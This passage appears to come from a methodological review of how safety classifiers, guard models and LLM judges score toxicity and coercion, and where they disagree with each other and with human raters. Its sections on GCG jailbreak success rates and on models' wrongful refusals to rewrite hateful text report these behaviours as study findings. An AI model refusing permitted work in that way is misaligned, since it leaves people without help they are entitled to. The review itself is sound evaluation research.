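The weights reflect a judgement about severity, and they can change which model looks safer. Suppose 4% of model X's responses are toxic and 1% are coercive, while 1% of model Y's are toxic and 2% are coercive. With equal weights, X scores 5 and Y scores 3, so Y looks safer. If coercion counts four times as much as toxicity, X scores 8 and Y scores 9, so X looks safer. They tie when coercion counts three times as much. Research on how much coerced users lose could inform the choice of weight, but someone still has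 to decide how to compare that loss with being insulted.

Setting a threshold involves a similar judgement. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. That limit is a probability of about 1% if L is 100 and 20% if L is 4.

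A combined figure also hides how much weaker the evidence is for coercion scores than for toxicity scores. Reporting the two separately lets readers apply their own weights and discount the weaker measurement.

### Severity levels and the prompt

Some evaluations replace probabilities with ordinal levels, which rank responses by severity but don't measure how far apart the levels are. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses four levels: safe (0), low (1), medium (2) and high (3). Human annotators rated 1,250 prompts and the responses to them from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each text's overall level is the highest of its four ratings. None of these categories matches toxicity or coercion exactly, but the method would work for both.

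Comparing the two levels shows whether a response made things better or worse. The response had a lower level than the prompt in 763 cases (61%), the same level in 447 (36%) and a higher level in 40 (3%). The 36% sounds worse than it is, because 364 of those 447 cases were safe prompts with safe responses. Separating the harmful prompts from the safe ones makes this clearer:

| | Lower level | Same level | Higher level |
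|---|---|---|---|
| 854 harmful prompts | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| 396 safe prompts | not possible | 364 | 32 |

These percentages also depend on the mix of prompts. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level, so the results don't estimate how often harm occurs in normal use. A test with more safe prompts would have a lower share of reductions even if the models behaved the same way.

A higher level isn't always a failure. In one case, the prompt was a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument. The response explained how the device crushed fingers, which raised the violence level from safe to medium, although a history teacher might have given the same answer.

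Comparing the response with the prompt would probably be less informative for coercion. Users often provoke toxicity with toxic prompts, but someone who asks for help with a tax return has done nothing coercive, so nearly every coercive response would count as an increase.

Averaging the levels again requires choosing weights. Of the 1,250 responses, 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. If these levels count as 1, 2 and 3, the seven high responses contribute 11% of the total severity. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the same seven contribute 59%. Reporting the number of responses at each level avoids this choice.

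Hu and colleagues also compared six models on another 600 prompts, and the safest model again depended on the summary used. The model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest share of harmful responses (8.0%, compared with 11.5% for GPT-4.1), but GPT-4.1 least often raised the level above the prompt's (3.5%, compared with 4.8%). Grok-4 did worst on both measures. GPT-5 labelled these responses using a written rubric. On the responses that people had labelled, a similar GPT-5 grader found 48% of the harmful ones, and only 23% of its harmful labels were correct. The small differences between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 could therefore come from the grader.

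## Would another classifier, or a later version, give the same result?

Another classifier, or a later version of the same one, would often give a different result. Another classifier can give the same responses a harm rate several times as high, sometimes because it is designed to detect a different harm. Updating a classifier can also change published results.

### Four classifiers on the same responses

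Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, took four well-known safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and classifier. They collected responses to all the prompts from five models, then ran every response through all four classifiers:

| Classifier | Benchmark it comes from | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic language |
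| ToxiGenRoBERTa | ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech |
| Llama2-13B-cls | HarmBench | Compliance with a harmful request |
| Longformer | DoNotAnswer | Failure to refuse a harmful request |

Four classifiers make six pairs, so the four benchmarks give 24 values of Cohen's kappa. Of these, 22 were below 0.20, and the highest was 0.384. Gugg and colleagues conclude that the classifiers show minimal consensus and that the benchmarks are a doubtful basis for decisions.

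Much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers detecting different things. Perspective and ToxiGenRoBERTa detect abusive or hateful language, while Longformer and Llama2-13B-cls detect whether the model went along with a request. If a model courteously explains how to forge a prescription, the HarmBench classifier should flag the response and Perspective should not. Kappa averages 0.17 for the eight comparisons within these groups and 0.016 for the 16 comparisons between them. The two highest values are 0.384 for Longformer with Llama2-13B-cls and 0.331 for Perspective with ToxiGenRoBERTa. Gugg and colleagues suggest that these two values reflect shared training data or similar architectures, but related targets seem a simpler explanation.

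Kappa also behaves oddly when one classifier flags far more than the other. The HarmBench classifier flagged an average of 36% of the models' responses to HarmBench prompts. Suppose Perspective flagged 1% of them, which is close to its rate on its own benchmark, and that the HarmBench classifier flagged all of those too. The two would agree on 65% of responses, and chance alone would produce 63.72%, so

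kappa = (0.6500 − 0.6372) / (1 − 0.6372) = 0.035

At these rates, the reported kappa of 0.006 is the highest this pair could have reached, however much their labels overlapped, so it was bound to be close to zero. In the extreme case where a classifier gives every text the same label, kappa is 0, as happened with some of the LLM judges in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026).

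Rare harm doesn't always make kappa this low, though, and two classifiers with similar targets can still agree fairly well. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, compared an LLM judge with WildGuard on 1,175 responses to direct requests. They agreed on 98.3% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.65. Those figures imply that the judge flagged about 3% of the responses and WildGuard about 2%.

The five models in the study, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, date from 2023 and 2024, so their harm rates are limited evidence about current models. The models' age probably doesn't explain the low agreement, though. If newer models comply less often, harm would be rarer, which would tend to lower kappa further.

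So 16 of the 24 values mostly reflect different targets and are weak evidence that any of the classifiers is unreliable. The other eight are a fairer test, but their average of 0.17 is still low. This is partly because harm is rare and partly because the targets still differ, since a model can fail to refuse a request without giving any real help. Classifier errors probably explain some of the rest. Gugg and colleagues report neither the raw agreement nor human labels for these responses, so readers can't work out from the paper how much each cause contributes.

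### Classifiers with the same target

A better test is to apply several classifiers to the same question. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) did this with eight evaluators and 1,040 responses to GCG, a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The estimated success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator.

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, so the differences in the success rate came entirely from about a tenth of the responses.

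Classifiers with similar rates can also disagree about individual responses. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 responses (6.3%) and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 58 (5.6%). But the study's error counts imply that they flagged at most 33 of the same responses, so the two tools are not interchangeable.

The threshold mattered as much as the choice of evaluator. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Another judge rated responses from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tested, because most of its ratings were close to 0 or 10.

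### Changing the task or the subject

Gugg and colleagues also tested whether each benchmark gives similar results when the task changes. They gave the models the same prompts but told them to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. These are the average shares of responses flagged across the five models:

| Benchmark | Direct response | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | 8.4% | 44.7% |
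| ToxiGen, hateful texts | 0.7% | 22.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| HarmBench | 36.1% | 16.2% |

Gugg and colleagues find the increases alarming because companies use models to summarise material such as chat histories. However, the models had instructions to capture the intent of the prompt without omitting anything, and an accurate summary of a hateful text will usually contain something hateful. A summary of a harmful request isn't a refusal, which would explain the rise on DoNotAnswer, and it doesn't carry out the request, which would explain the fall on HarmBench. The results show that a harm rate for one task is a poor predictor of the rate for another, but not that the models became less safe.

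To test the effect of subject matter, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to be about finance, sports, social media or chemical engineering while keeping their intent. Perspective then flagged fewer responses. On toxic prompts, its average flagging rate fell from 3.7% to 2.2% for social media and 0.5% for chemical engineering. Gugg and colleagues infer that technical vocabulary easily causes classifiers to miss toxicity. That may be right, but the models may also have written less toxic responses to the rewritten prompts.

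The change of subject had its largest effects on HarmBench. Mistral-7B complied with 89.0% of the original requests, 81.9% of the chemical engineering versions and 15.2% of the finance versions. It was the least safe of the five models on the original prompts but came third on the finance versions. (The paper also reports a significant increase in flags on ToxiGen's neutral texts for finance and chemical engineering. Its own table gives 0.0% for all five models in both, so this looks like a mistake.)

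### Rescoring old responses

A classifier can later give the same responses different scores, even if its name hasn't changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored stored texts with Perspective to see whether published results still held (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*).

Gehman and colleagues had scored the RealToxicityPrompts texts by September 2020, and 21,744 of the prompts counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% by these counts, although their paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

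Many of these changes look like improvements. Pozzobon and colleagues found that prompts containing words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent among those that stopped counting as toxic. Some of the largest drops in score were for prompts with technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and some of the largest rises were for prompts with slurs. But old and new scores are hard to compare even when the classifier has improved.

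Perspective's threat score, the closest of its scores to coercion, changed the most. The distance between the old and new distributions was 0.189 for threat and 0.097 for toxicity. This distance is roughly how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

The update also changed rankings. Stanford's HELM benchmark had scored each of 37 models when it was added, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored responses in April 2023. For three of the models, the table shows the share of responses to toxic prompts that counted as toxic. Rank 1 is the least toxic.

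| Model | Published share | Rescored share | Published rank | Rescored rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 (OpenAI) | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| stanford-online-all-v4-s3 (Anthropic) | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |

The last model's share didn't change, but it dropped three places because other models moved past it. The first model moved up 12 places on a difference of 1.7 percentage points, so the models in this part of the ranking were too close together for their order to mean much. The least toxic models kept roughly the same ranks.

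Silent retraining is most misleading when researchers compare a new method with published scores for older ones. The 2022 paper on UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared its results with scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's responses a few months later, their expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. A shift of that size could make a new method look much better than an old one even if both produced the same text.

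Researchers often scored responses with the current version but still used the 2020 scores to separate toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. By the current version's standard, nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic were no longer toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' toxicity figures rose, especially for toxic prompts.

Perspective did not let users choose a version, so they could not avoid these problems by staying on an old one. Its developers announced some updates in an online group but warned that they could not announce them all.

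### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is keeping Perspective running until 31 December 2026, but it stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and is not helping users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a standalone service of this kind.

After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old responses or score new models with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested Perspective itself or used it as a baseline, and 18 critiqued it.

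The researchers also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each request because Perspective doesn't report which version produced a score. The release contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available.

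A developer can run a new classifier on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive has no scores for new responses, and its scores date from 2026, so developers can't use it to reproduce results from older versions. Converting one classifier's scores to the other's might also fail on text unlike the archived datasets, much as calibration can vary with the model being scored.

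Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. This would hardly affect the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but it could leave most of a long chatbot response unscored. A replacement classifier that processes the whole response may detect more toxicity simply because it scores more text.

The researchers propose ten requirements for a replacement. The five technical ones are that it should:

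- have citable versions
- state what it measures and where that stops applying
- take into account who is speaking, to whom and in what context
- return scores that reflect how much people agree
- report its performance separately for each language

The other five concern governance. The replacement should be independent of any company, open to inspection, defined together with affected communities, audited by outsiders and funded by several institutions.

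According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity from its training data. The model behind OpenAI's moderation alias, "omni-moderation-latest", can change. Guard models that take a written policy leave the definition to whoever writes the policy, and people seldom track versions of these policies. An evaluator can make the measurement repeatable by downloading the guard model and saving the policy with the results, though the policy may still define the harm poorly.

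### What to fix and record

LLM judges that run as online services can change in the same way as Perspective. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that Google announced that, from 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash would answer all requests made to Gemini 2.5 Pro through its developer service. A script that names the old model as its judge could therefore return ratings from the new one. Google is also removing the sampling settings, which control how random a model's answers are, so an evaluator could not keep those fixed either.

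The safest choice for a result that others may need to repeat is a classifier with downloadable weights. Whichever classifier an evaluator uses, they should save:

- the prompts and full responses, with the settings that produced them
- the exact version of the classifier, or the model name and date of scoring if it is an online service
- the text the classifier received, including whether it saw the prompt and whether anything was cut off
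- the judge's instructions or the guard model's policy, word for word
- the raw scores as well as the flags
- the threshold, and whether a score exactly equal to it counts as harmful
- the formula for the final figure, including the number of responses per prompt

Small details, such as how a score on the threshold is counted, can matter. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not. A later reader can use the raw scores to apply either rule, or score the saved responses with a different classifier.

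Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend keeping a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the evaluator rescores whenever they add a model. Suppose a classifier flagged 50 of 500 control texts in January and flags 35 of them in June. Since the texts are the same, the classifier must have changed, and the evaluator should rescore every earlier model's responses before comparing them with a new model's. The set should include many borderline texts, because those are the most likely to change labels. An LLM judge's scores can also vary between runs, so it helps to score the control set several times at the start to measure the normal variation.

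The judge's instructions matter even more for coercion, which has no standard definition. If one evaluator tells the judge to count any penalty for refusing as coercion, and another tells it to count only penalties that leave the user worse off than they ought to be, their coercion rates measure different things. Evaluators also need to save the whole conversation and any background facts the judge received, because a coercion score can depend on them, as the tax assistant's did.

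## Where do classifiers and human raters disagree, and why?

When few of a model's responses are harmful, human raters may find that most of the responses a classifier flags are harmless. Many of these errors are linked to features of the text, such as a word for a minority group, a dialect, or the word "you". A classifier can therefore misjudge one model more than another even when its overall agreement with raters is high. Nearly all of the evidence concerns toxicity, because researchers have few human labels for coercion.

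### Flags on a detoxified model

In an early example from DeepMind, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used three methods to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed web pages with high Perspective scores from its training data, used a second classifier to pick a harmless continuation from up to four per prompt, and steered the model with PPLM as it wrote. With all three methods combined, the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt as toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

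The researchers then compared the scores with human judgement. For each version of the model, they chose 300 continuations, including more high-scoring ones than a random sample would. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each continuation, using labels adapted from Perspective's instructions. On average, the raters also judged versions with lower Perspective scores to be less toxic.

High scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters judged a smaller share to be toxic as the detoxification got stronger, and after the strongest measures most of these flags were false positives. The result for all three methods together is shaky because only three of its samples reached the top band of scores, but the trend across the other versions is better evidence.

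Perspective also became worse at ranking individual continuations. The rank correlation between its scores and the raters' averages was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest filtering of the training data, and 0.17 when the researchers filtered the output as well. But it returned to 0.49 when they added PPLM, so stronger detoxification doesn't always lower the correlation.

### How rare harm makes flags unreliable

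A classifier's flags can become less reliable even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. Suppose that it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that detoxification lowers a model's harm rate from 20% to 1%. For 10,000 responses, the results would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 400 | 495 |
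| Share of all responses flagged | 22% | 5.9% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 15% |

After detoxification, only 90 of the 585 flags are correct. The harm rate is a twentieth of what it was, but the classifier still flags about a quarter as many responses as before, and it would flag 5% of responses even if none were harmful. For half of the flags to be correct at a harm rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9%.

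Detoxification probably makes the problem worse than the table shows. Filtering with one classifier removes the toxic text that classifiers detect easily. The remaining toxic text is harder to detect, so recall falls too.

The table also assumes that all harmless responses are equally likely to be flagged, but classifiers flag some kinds of harmless text far more often than others.

### Profanity and identity terms

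Classifiers had learned many harmless uses of profanity by 2021, although the word "stupid" greatly raised Detoxify's score for a sentence about an essay. That year, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of hateful and harmless test sentences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that the four classifiers in that test handled sentences such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly. But they were only roughly 18% to 40% accurate on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data had plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

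Ordinary words for groups of people cause errors too. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. In a rough check of 50 such continuations, one of the researchers judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

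More recent work on language models also suggests that subject matter causes more errors than swearing does. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine models' wrongful refusals to rewrite hateful text in a harmless way. Swear words mattered less than the meaning of the text, and texts about nationality, religion or political ideology were over-represented among the refusals. This is indirect evidence about judges, because a refusal isn't a harm score. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) studied toxicity judgements directly and found that political themes had the strongest association with false positives. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the more advanced models in the study, had sharper associations than weaker models did.

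Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models, in 11 languages. They used sentences that look alike but serve different purposes, such as a slur in an attack and the same slur in solidarity. In each language, they compared how well each system separated harmful from harmless sentences with the accuracy of an individual native speaker. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, so the two guard models fell short in at least 18 of their 22. Because the sentences were chosen to be confusing, these results don't show how often guard models make such mistakes on ordinary responses.

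### Dialect and language

Welbl and colleagues also used Perspective to score tweets in African American English and in a variety of English associated with white users. It scored 27.9% of the first group above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the second. The tweets may also have differed in content, so this gap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

The researchers then used tweets from both groups as prompts. Based on Perspective scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for the other variety. Human raters gave the two groups nearly equal average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10. The comparison isn't exact, because the first measure uses the highest of 25 scores and the second is an average over 100 samples per group. Still, the results suggest that Perspective exaggerated the gap in the model's output.

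Researchers have two explanations for such errors. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports a similar bias in one of Unitary's older classifiers and attributes it to the scarcity of the dialect in the training data. A 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, described by Sabadin and colleagues, suggests that biased labels also contribute. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. A classifier trained on biased labels could agree perfectly with its raters and still treat speakers of the dialect unfairly, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

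These dialect results all come from older classifiers. The evidence on current guard models covers languages rather than dialects. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, more capable systems did better in nine of the 11 languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. An average over all 11 would make such a system look usable in the two languages where it is little better than guessing.

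### Implicit harm

Classifiers also miss harm that people recognize, especially when the wording is mild. Perspective's threat score, for example, detected only 0.5% of the implicit threats in ThreatCore. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guard models detected hateful and toxic text well but stereotypes about demographic groups poorly. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 0 to 90 across datasets.

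Part of that range exists because developers don't train guard models to flag every stereotype. But the range still matters when comparing models. If one model's harmful responses are mostly insults and another's are mostly polite stereotypes, a guard model may rate the second as safer even if human raters find equally many harmful responses from each.

### Missing context

Sometimes the text alone doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is toxic. Welbl and colleagues told their raters to judge each continuation in light of its prompt, giving the example prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live". The continuation "in nice houses" is toxic because it extends the insult, but "in squalor" is not. A classifier that receives only the continuation can't make this distinction.

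Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human raters on longer continuations. The researchers found that the usual limit of 20 tokens often left too little text to judge, and could cut a word into a fragment that looked like profanity. They therefore allowed up to 100 tokens in the human evaluation and removed incomplete sentences.

The facts needed to recognise coercion may lie outside the conversation. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is a grooming tactic when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but an older sibling may send it to keep a present secret. They know of no public dataset, in any language, that contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. Without one, nobody can measure how often a classifier confuses a coercive message with a harmless one that uses the same words.

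### The word "you"

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), the most detailed recent study of a single error, compares Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Each comment usually had four raters and counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. The raters found 7.6% of the comments toxic, and Haiku flagged 22%.

Haiku's false positives rose steeply with the number of second-person words, such as "you" and "your". The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that the raters considered non-toxic:

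| Labeler | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Longer comments contain more of these words, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length.

People often say "you" when they are arguing, so these figures don't show that the word itself causes the flags. To test whether it does, Yue and Vance changed the second-person words in 24,116 comments, replacing "you" with "they", "your" with "their", and so on. Haiku labeled the original and edited comments shuffled together. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they".

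Changing "you" to "they" reduced the flagged share of non-toxic comments by 4.8 percentage points among those with one second-person word and by 12.0 points among those with four or more. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic comments raised the flagged share by about 5 points.

The pronouns cause some of the flags. In the table, Haiku's flag rate was about 39 points higher for comments with four or more second-person words than for those with none, and removing the words closed only about a third of that gap. The rest presumably comes from things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement.

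Some of Haiku's supposed errors are also debatable. For example, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic but many people would consider an insult. But even among comments for which no rater reported toxicity, an insult or anything similar, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. It seems unlikely that the raters missed that many insults.

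The bias was strong enough to reverse a finding about online discussions. With each level of replies, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the raters but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often than opening comments do. On a 5% sample of the articles, editing the pronouns removed about two-thirds of the distortion.

Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased the distortion among replies. Context had the opposite effect on people. On a subset of the replies, raters who saw the previous comment called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who didn't.

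Yue and Vance found a smaller version of the bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in a set of dialogues between people and chatbots. In those dialogues, Haiku flagged safe messages with a second-person word no more often than those without one (a difference of −0.2 points), but it flagged messages with three or more such words more often than those with none. Most safe messages in the dialogues address the other party, so "you" is normal in them. The 51% figure for news comments is therefore a poor guide to how Haiku would treat a chatbot's responses.

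### How high agreement can hide a bias

An overall agreement figure mixes all the responses together, so it can't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that two models each give harmful responses 5% of the time. Model A's harmless responses never address the user, and model B's always do. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful responses from both models, 1% of A's harmless responses and 5% of B's. The flagged shares are

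A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.5%

B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.3%

The classifier makes model B look about 70% more harmful than model A, though the two are equally harmful. With equal numbers of responses from each model, it still agrees with the raters on 97% of responses, and kappa is 0.71. An evaluator who reported only agreement and kappa would have no reason to doubt the comparison.

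When Yue and Vance tried to improve Haiku's labels, giving it eight labeled examples raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the false rise in toxicity by 0.29 points per level. Telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the false rise. They prove that even labels with a kappa of 0.9 could show either a clear rise or a clear fall, so they check the final result against human labels instead of certifying the labeler.

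For language models, a simple precaution is to have raters label some responses from every model and compute the false-positive rate separately for each. In the example above, the rates would be 1% for A and 5% for B. With few labeled responses, though, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### LLM judges and human raters

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on pairs of model responses. Trained annotators had decided which response in each of 2,303 pairs was safer, or whether the two were tied. On the 428 pairs about toxicity, the judges disagreed with the annotators 30% to 36% of the time, compared with the two-thirds expected from random guessing among three answers. The annotators had more detailed instructions than the judges, which may explain some of the disagreements.

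The researchers also tested whether style affects the verdict. They gave each judge two responses that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic response almost every time. In more realistic comparisons between two models' responses, adding an apology changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29.

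Length had little effect on win rates, which moved by less than 2.5 points when the researchers reworded responses to be longer without changing their meaning. Earlier tests may have confused length with added information, which could explain why LLM judges are often said to favor longer answers.

Judges that agreed more often with human annotators were not consistently less influenced by style. Llama 3 70B had one of the highest agreement rates (71% over all the pairs), yet it strongly favored the apologetic copies. Command R Plus had one of the lowest (62%), and apologies had almost no effect on its choices. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by recognizing apologies, but it may agree with people less often on responses without them.

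These judges date from 2024, but some newer ones are also sensitive to style. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that adding text around an unchanged response can reverse some judges' verdicts but barely affects others.

Wording and language can also change a judge's verdict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same responses in English and in five machine translations. They had no human labels, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. The judges were more consistent on violence and other overt harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Agreement between each judge's safety verdicts in different languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice, excluding one judge that called every response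 safe or every response unsafe. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the overt harms.

Command-A has the lowest of those values, 0.09. Its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time only because it gave almost every response the same label.

The judges sometimes disagreed about what counts as unsafe rather than about the response itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

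### Cases of good agreement

LLM judges and people agree much better when the question is whether a model complied with a harmful request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labeled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.86. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) combined the votes of three LLM judges and compared the result with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. The combined verdict matched the human label about 94% of the time (kappa 0.88).

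Compliance is usually easier to recognize than toxicity, and much easier than manipulation, where the judge's agreement with experts on hard cases was barely above chance. The test samples also contained far more harmful responses than a typical model would produce. If the second study's 6% error rate applied equally to harmful and harmless responses, and only 1% of a model's responses were harmful, about 14% of the flagged responses would be harmful.

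For toxicity, classifiers and human raters agree more about whether a model has improved than about single responses. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced AURA, a method that weakens the parts of a model most active on toxic text. AURA lowered a classifier's toxicity scores for all seven models tested. To check this result, the researchers showed people pairs of continuations, one written with AURA and one without, for 100 prompts per model. Five annotators judged each pair.

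The annotators considered the AURA version less toxic in 35% of cases, the original less toxic in 14%, and the two equally toxic in the rest. The results for individual models also broadly match the classifier's. The classifier measured the smallest reduction in toxicity for GPT2-XL, a factor of 1.3, and annotators preferred its AURA version by only 28% to 23%. For Falcon-7B, the classifier measured a reduction by a factor of 2.1, and annotators preferred the AURA version by 44% to 10%.

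The annotators also found the AURA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. Some continuations may therefore have seemed less toxic partly because they made less sense.

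## Whose judgement should count when raters disagree with each other?

No way of combining several ratings into one reference label is neutral, because every method gives some raters more influence than others. Majority vote, the usual rule, works well when nearly everyone agrees, but people often disagree about toxicity, partly because of their beliefs.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five raters judge each of four comments:

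| | Say toxic | Say non-toxic | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 5 | 0 | Toxic |
| Comment B | 3 | 2 | Toxic |
| Comment C | 2 | 3 | Non-toxic |
| Comment D | 0 | 5 | Non-toxic |

Comments A and B get the same label, even though two of the five raters disagree with it for B. Comment C gets the opposite label because of a single vote. The label also doesn't show who disagreed. The two dissenters on B might be careless, or they might be the only raters who belong to the group that the comment insults.

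A 3-to-2 label is unstable as well. If 60% of all readers would call comment B toxic, most of a new panel of five would call it non-toxic 32% of the time. A classifier that correctly predicted what most readers think would then be marked wrong.

### The limit on measured accuracy

A classifier that gives each comment one label can't match every rater when raters disagree. The label "toxic" matches all five raters on comment A, but no label can match more than three on comment B. If half the comments in a dataset were like A and half like B, the best possible classifier would match 80% of the individual ratings and 100% of the majority labels.

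In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated how well a perfect classifier, one that always gives the majority label, would match the opinions of individual raters on 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had collected ratings for. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, the classifier scored 1.0 against majority labels but 0.734 against individual opinions. Its recall was 0.494, so about half of all "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most raters considered non-toxic. When the task was to pick the right meaning of a word in a sentence, a perfect classifier agreed with 99.7% of opinions.

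A real classifier, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against individual opinions. The second score is almost as good as the perfect classifier's, so most of what looks like classifier error to a single reader is disagreement between readers.

The 0.734 isn't a strict ceiling, though. The perfect classifier outputs only yes or no, and one that predicted the share of raters who object could rank comments somewhat better. A classifier can also raise its recall by flagging more comments. The real classifier's recall was 0.499, slightly above the perfect classifier's.

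### Separating slips from differences of view

Some disagreement is just error, because raters get tired, misread a comment or click the wrong button. Jigsaw's data allow a check on this, since they include about 100,000 labels from raters who saw the same comment more than once. Gordon and colleagues assume that each rater has a usual answer to a comment and departs from it with probability p. Two answers from the same rater differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction, r, is

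r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

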